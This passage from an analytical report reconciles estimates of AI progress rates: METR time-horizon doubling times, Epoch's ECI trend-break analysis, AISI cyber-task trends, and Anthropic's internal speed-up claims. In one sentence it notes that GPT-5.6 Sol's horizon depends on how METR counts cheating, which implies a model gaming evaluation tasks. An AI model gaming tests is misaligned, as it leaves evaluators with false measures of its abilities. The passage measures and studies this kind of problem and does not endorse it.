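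Here h₀ is the horizon at the start. The logarithm rises in a straight line, so a horizon that grows exponentially in hours and an index that gains the same number of points every year can describe the same progress. Epoch's rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon converts one into the other:

| Series | Reported rate | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
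| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |
| ECI, before April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 1.7 |
| ECI, April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 3.1 |
| ECI, since September 2024 | 14 points a year | 2.8 |
| AISI cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 1.5 |
| AISI cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 2.6 |

The "steady" ECI and METR's "exponential" horizon since 2023 both work out at 2.8 doublings a year. This removes the apparent conflict between a straight line and an exponential curve, but it doesn't confirm either series, because the 5-point rule comes from comparing the two. A speed-up here means more doublings a year than before.

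### How the starting date changes the answer

All three of METR's doubling times end with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so none of them can show whether progress sped up in 2026. They differ because they start at different dates. A simple calculation with two models at a time shows how much this matters:

| Starting model | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Doubling time to Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) |
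|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 151 days |
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 3.6 | 116 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 113 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 188 days |

The two versions of GPT-4 came out eight months apart and had almost the same horizon. Starting the trend after that flat period instead of before it cuts the doubling time from 151 days to 116. Starting it with GPT-5 gives 188 days, which looks like a slowdown.

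An error in one horizon matters more over a shorter period. If the value for Opus 4.5 is wrong by a factor of 2, the first doubling time could be from 131 to 179 days. For GPT-5, the same error is larger than the whole increase. METR's estimates are steadier because it fits a line through several models, but its interval for the period since 2023 still runs from 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

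The doubling time also depends on the task set. On METR's previous set, it was 109 days since 2024 instead of 89. These figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction. Lowering the horizon of Opus 4.5 by the maximum of 20% would lengthen the 116 days in the table to 122.

### Did growth change pace in 2024?

To test whether the pace of progress had changed, Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the ECI. It then compared how well their scores fitted a single straight line and two straight lines that meet at a bend. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 fitted best.

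Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used measures that penalize extra parameters. On the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better, the single line scored 48.8 and the bent line 43.6. The relative support for the bent line is therefore:

e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2) = 13.5

A stricter measure, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), favored the bent line by a factor of 5.7. Epoch also randomly resampled the records 2,000 times. The bent line scored better in about 90% of the resamples on the AIC and 80% on the BIC. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

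This is decent evidence that growth was faster after 2024, but the ratio of 13.5 overstates its strength. The AIC penalizes extra parameters too little with only 17 data points, and the standard correction for small samples reduces the ratio to about 4. Even the corrected ratio doesn't fully account for the search through 5,000 dates.

The bent line may also misdescribe what happened, because it cannot represent a jump. In Epoch's data, the frontier went through three phases:

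| Period | Gain in ECI points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to o1 (December 2024) | 15.0 | 22 |
| o1 to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11.7 | 13 |

This looks more like a flat year followed by a burst and then moderate growth than a single switch from slow to fast progress. The flat year may be an error, since the interval for GPT-4's score runs from 115 to 133.

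Epoch notes that the bend roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. However, the 90% interval for the date of the bend ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. A jump in scores in September could explain the mismatch, because a connected line must start bending before the jump. Epoch's dashboard somewhat supports the link with reasoning models, since the best score among models without reasoning has risen by only 6 points a year.

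Epoch did not test a smooth curve that keeps getting steeper. Such a curve would predict faster growth in 2026 than in 2025, which doesn't fit the straight line of 14 points a year on the November dashboard.

The same line is evidence against a second speed-up in 2026, but a recent one might not be visible yet. If growth had risen from 14 points a year to 20 in the last six months, the frontier would be only 3 points above the line. A single leading model's score is often uncertain by that much. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

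### Readings at the edge of the tasks

METR's January task set contains nothing longer than 30 hours, which limits how well METR's time horizon can show whether AI progress sped up in 2026. If the best horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow about sevenfold in a year, from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 37 hours in November 2026. If it doubled every 89 days, it would grow 17-fold, to about 92 hours. These predictions are far enough apart to test in principle, but both exceed the longest tasks in the set.

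The horizons METR has published for 2026 models are therefore weak evidence about the pace. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is wide enough to be consistent with either rate. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon is best read as "at least 16 hours". METR's chart had no newer models as of 2 September, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no horizon. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested separately in June, the value depends almost entirely on how METR counts cheating. The longer tasks in METR's November update may give firmer values.

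The limit affects the 80% horizon less because that horizon is much shorter. Naam gives METR's value for Mythos Preview as about three hours. AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onward and got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, which is hardly a speed-up. But the longest tasks still influence the 80% horizon through the fitted curve.

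AISI's cyber tasks have also become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI can tell that both models are above the old trend, but it cannot tell how far above or whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

### Is the cyber speed-up real?

Changes in test conditions probably don't explain the cyber results, because AISI gives every model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so the cap probably makes growth look slower than it is. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

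The trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any one model either. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The drop from 8 months to 4.7 is harder to interpret. The newer estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If the older estimate covered a longer period, part of the change comes from the later starting date, as it does with METR's figures.

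Simulated attacks on small company networks provide separate evidence. These exercises have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one exercise, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Two exercises are too few to measure a rate of progress, but the results make it less likely that the high scores are a quirk of the shorter tasks.

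Cyber ability may therefore have improved faster than general ability in 2026. That would be a real divergence, and it is compatible with a steady ECI because the ECI averages over many kinds of work.

### OpenAI's research tasks

Naam mainly compares levels. Using the 5-point rule, he estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours on METR's tasks, 16 times the 15 minutes he reads from OpenAI's data. He concludes that real AI research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, but concedes that the comparison is not like for like.

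A gap of this size is common between different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although both were growing at similar rates. A short horizon on research tasks therefore doesn't mean that progress on them is slow. Progress could still be slow, though, since the same analysis found that the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

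The stronger claim is that the research horizon did not grow. Naam bases this on July's results, which were similar to the average for January to July. But July is only three months after the middle of that period. If the horizon had doubled every 4.2 months, July's horizon would have been about 1.6 times the average. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success on a given task. If the same slope applied to research tasks, the success rate on a 15-minute task would have been about 86% in July, compared with an average of 80% for the whole period.

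A 6-point difference is easy to miss, especially when there are few tasks. Comparing January with July would be a better test, because the expected difference is 14 points (72% against 86%).

The tasks may also have changed. As models improve, researchers are likely to give them harder tasks, including harder tasks of the same length, so success rates could stay level while ability rises. OpenAI could check this by running its January and July models on the same set of research tasks.

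### Anthropic's unreleased models

OpenAI's research figures and the Anthropic figures in METR's November report both come from developers measuring their own models. METR is independent and takes no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it relied on internal data and interviews that Anthropic provided over 11 weeks. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that the index is Anthropic's own version of the ECI and that outsiders can't see the data.

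The report also covers different models from those on Epoch's dashboard. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones, which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

The ECI can give a rough idea of how a steady public frontier and a speed-up of 1.9 times at Anthropic could both be correct. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year. Growth 1.9 times as fast would add about 24 points in the following year, which breaks down as follows:

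| Part of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Growth of the public frontier | 14 |
| Catching up with the frontier (Sonnet 4.5 was 4 points behind GPT-5 Pro) | 4 |
| Unreleased models ahead of the public frontier | 6 |

At 14 points a year, a 6-point lead is about five months of progress, which is plausible for models that have just finished training. This calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic's index may use a different scale and the older scores are uncertain by several points.

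The 6 points could be an artifact. If analysts date older models by their release and new ones by the end of their training, the switch adds several months of progress to the latest year. Dating both groups the same way would remove that effect. But adding five months would make a steady rate look only about 40% faster over one year (17 months of progress in 12), so the switch can't account for the whole speed-up. The 95% interval for METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

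*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports two other doubts from METR. The faster pace may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

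Training compute is another possible explanation. Earlier in the year, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR now says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Outsiders must take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them as a way to avoid helping others go faster and promises a report of Anthropic's own analysis.

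### What is left of the disagreement

The case for a speed-up in 2024 is fairly good. For 2026, the evidence comes mainly from cyber tasks and one company's internal data, while the public ECI shows no further change in pace.

| Disagreement | Outcome | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential horizons against a steady index | Dissolves: the rates are similar in the same unit | Nothing further needed |
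| METR's 89, 131 and 196 days | Mostly dissolves: the starting dates differ | An interval for the period since 2024, with the corrected horizons |
| Epoch's "sped up" against its steady 14 points a year | Dissolves: the change came in 2024 and the steady growth followed | A test of a jump and a smooth curve against the bend, with data through 2026 |
| METR's horizons in 2026 | Remains: the newest values are lower bounds or unreliable | Tasks of up to 100 hours or more with measured human times, run on Opus 4.5 and current models |
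| AISI's cyber trend against the ECI | Remains: cyber ability may have pulled ahead | Longer cyber tasks with measured human times, run on old and new models with the same token budget |
| OpenAI's 15 minutes against METR's hours | Shrinks: the work differs, and a gap in level is not a gap in growth | January and July models run on one fixed set of research tasks |
| Anthropic's 1.9 times against the steady ECI | Shrinks: catching up and unreleased models could explain much of it | Epoch's index applied to Anthropic's released and unreleased models, all dated by the end of training |
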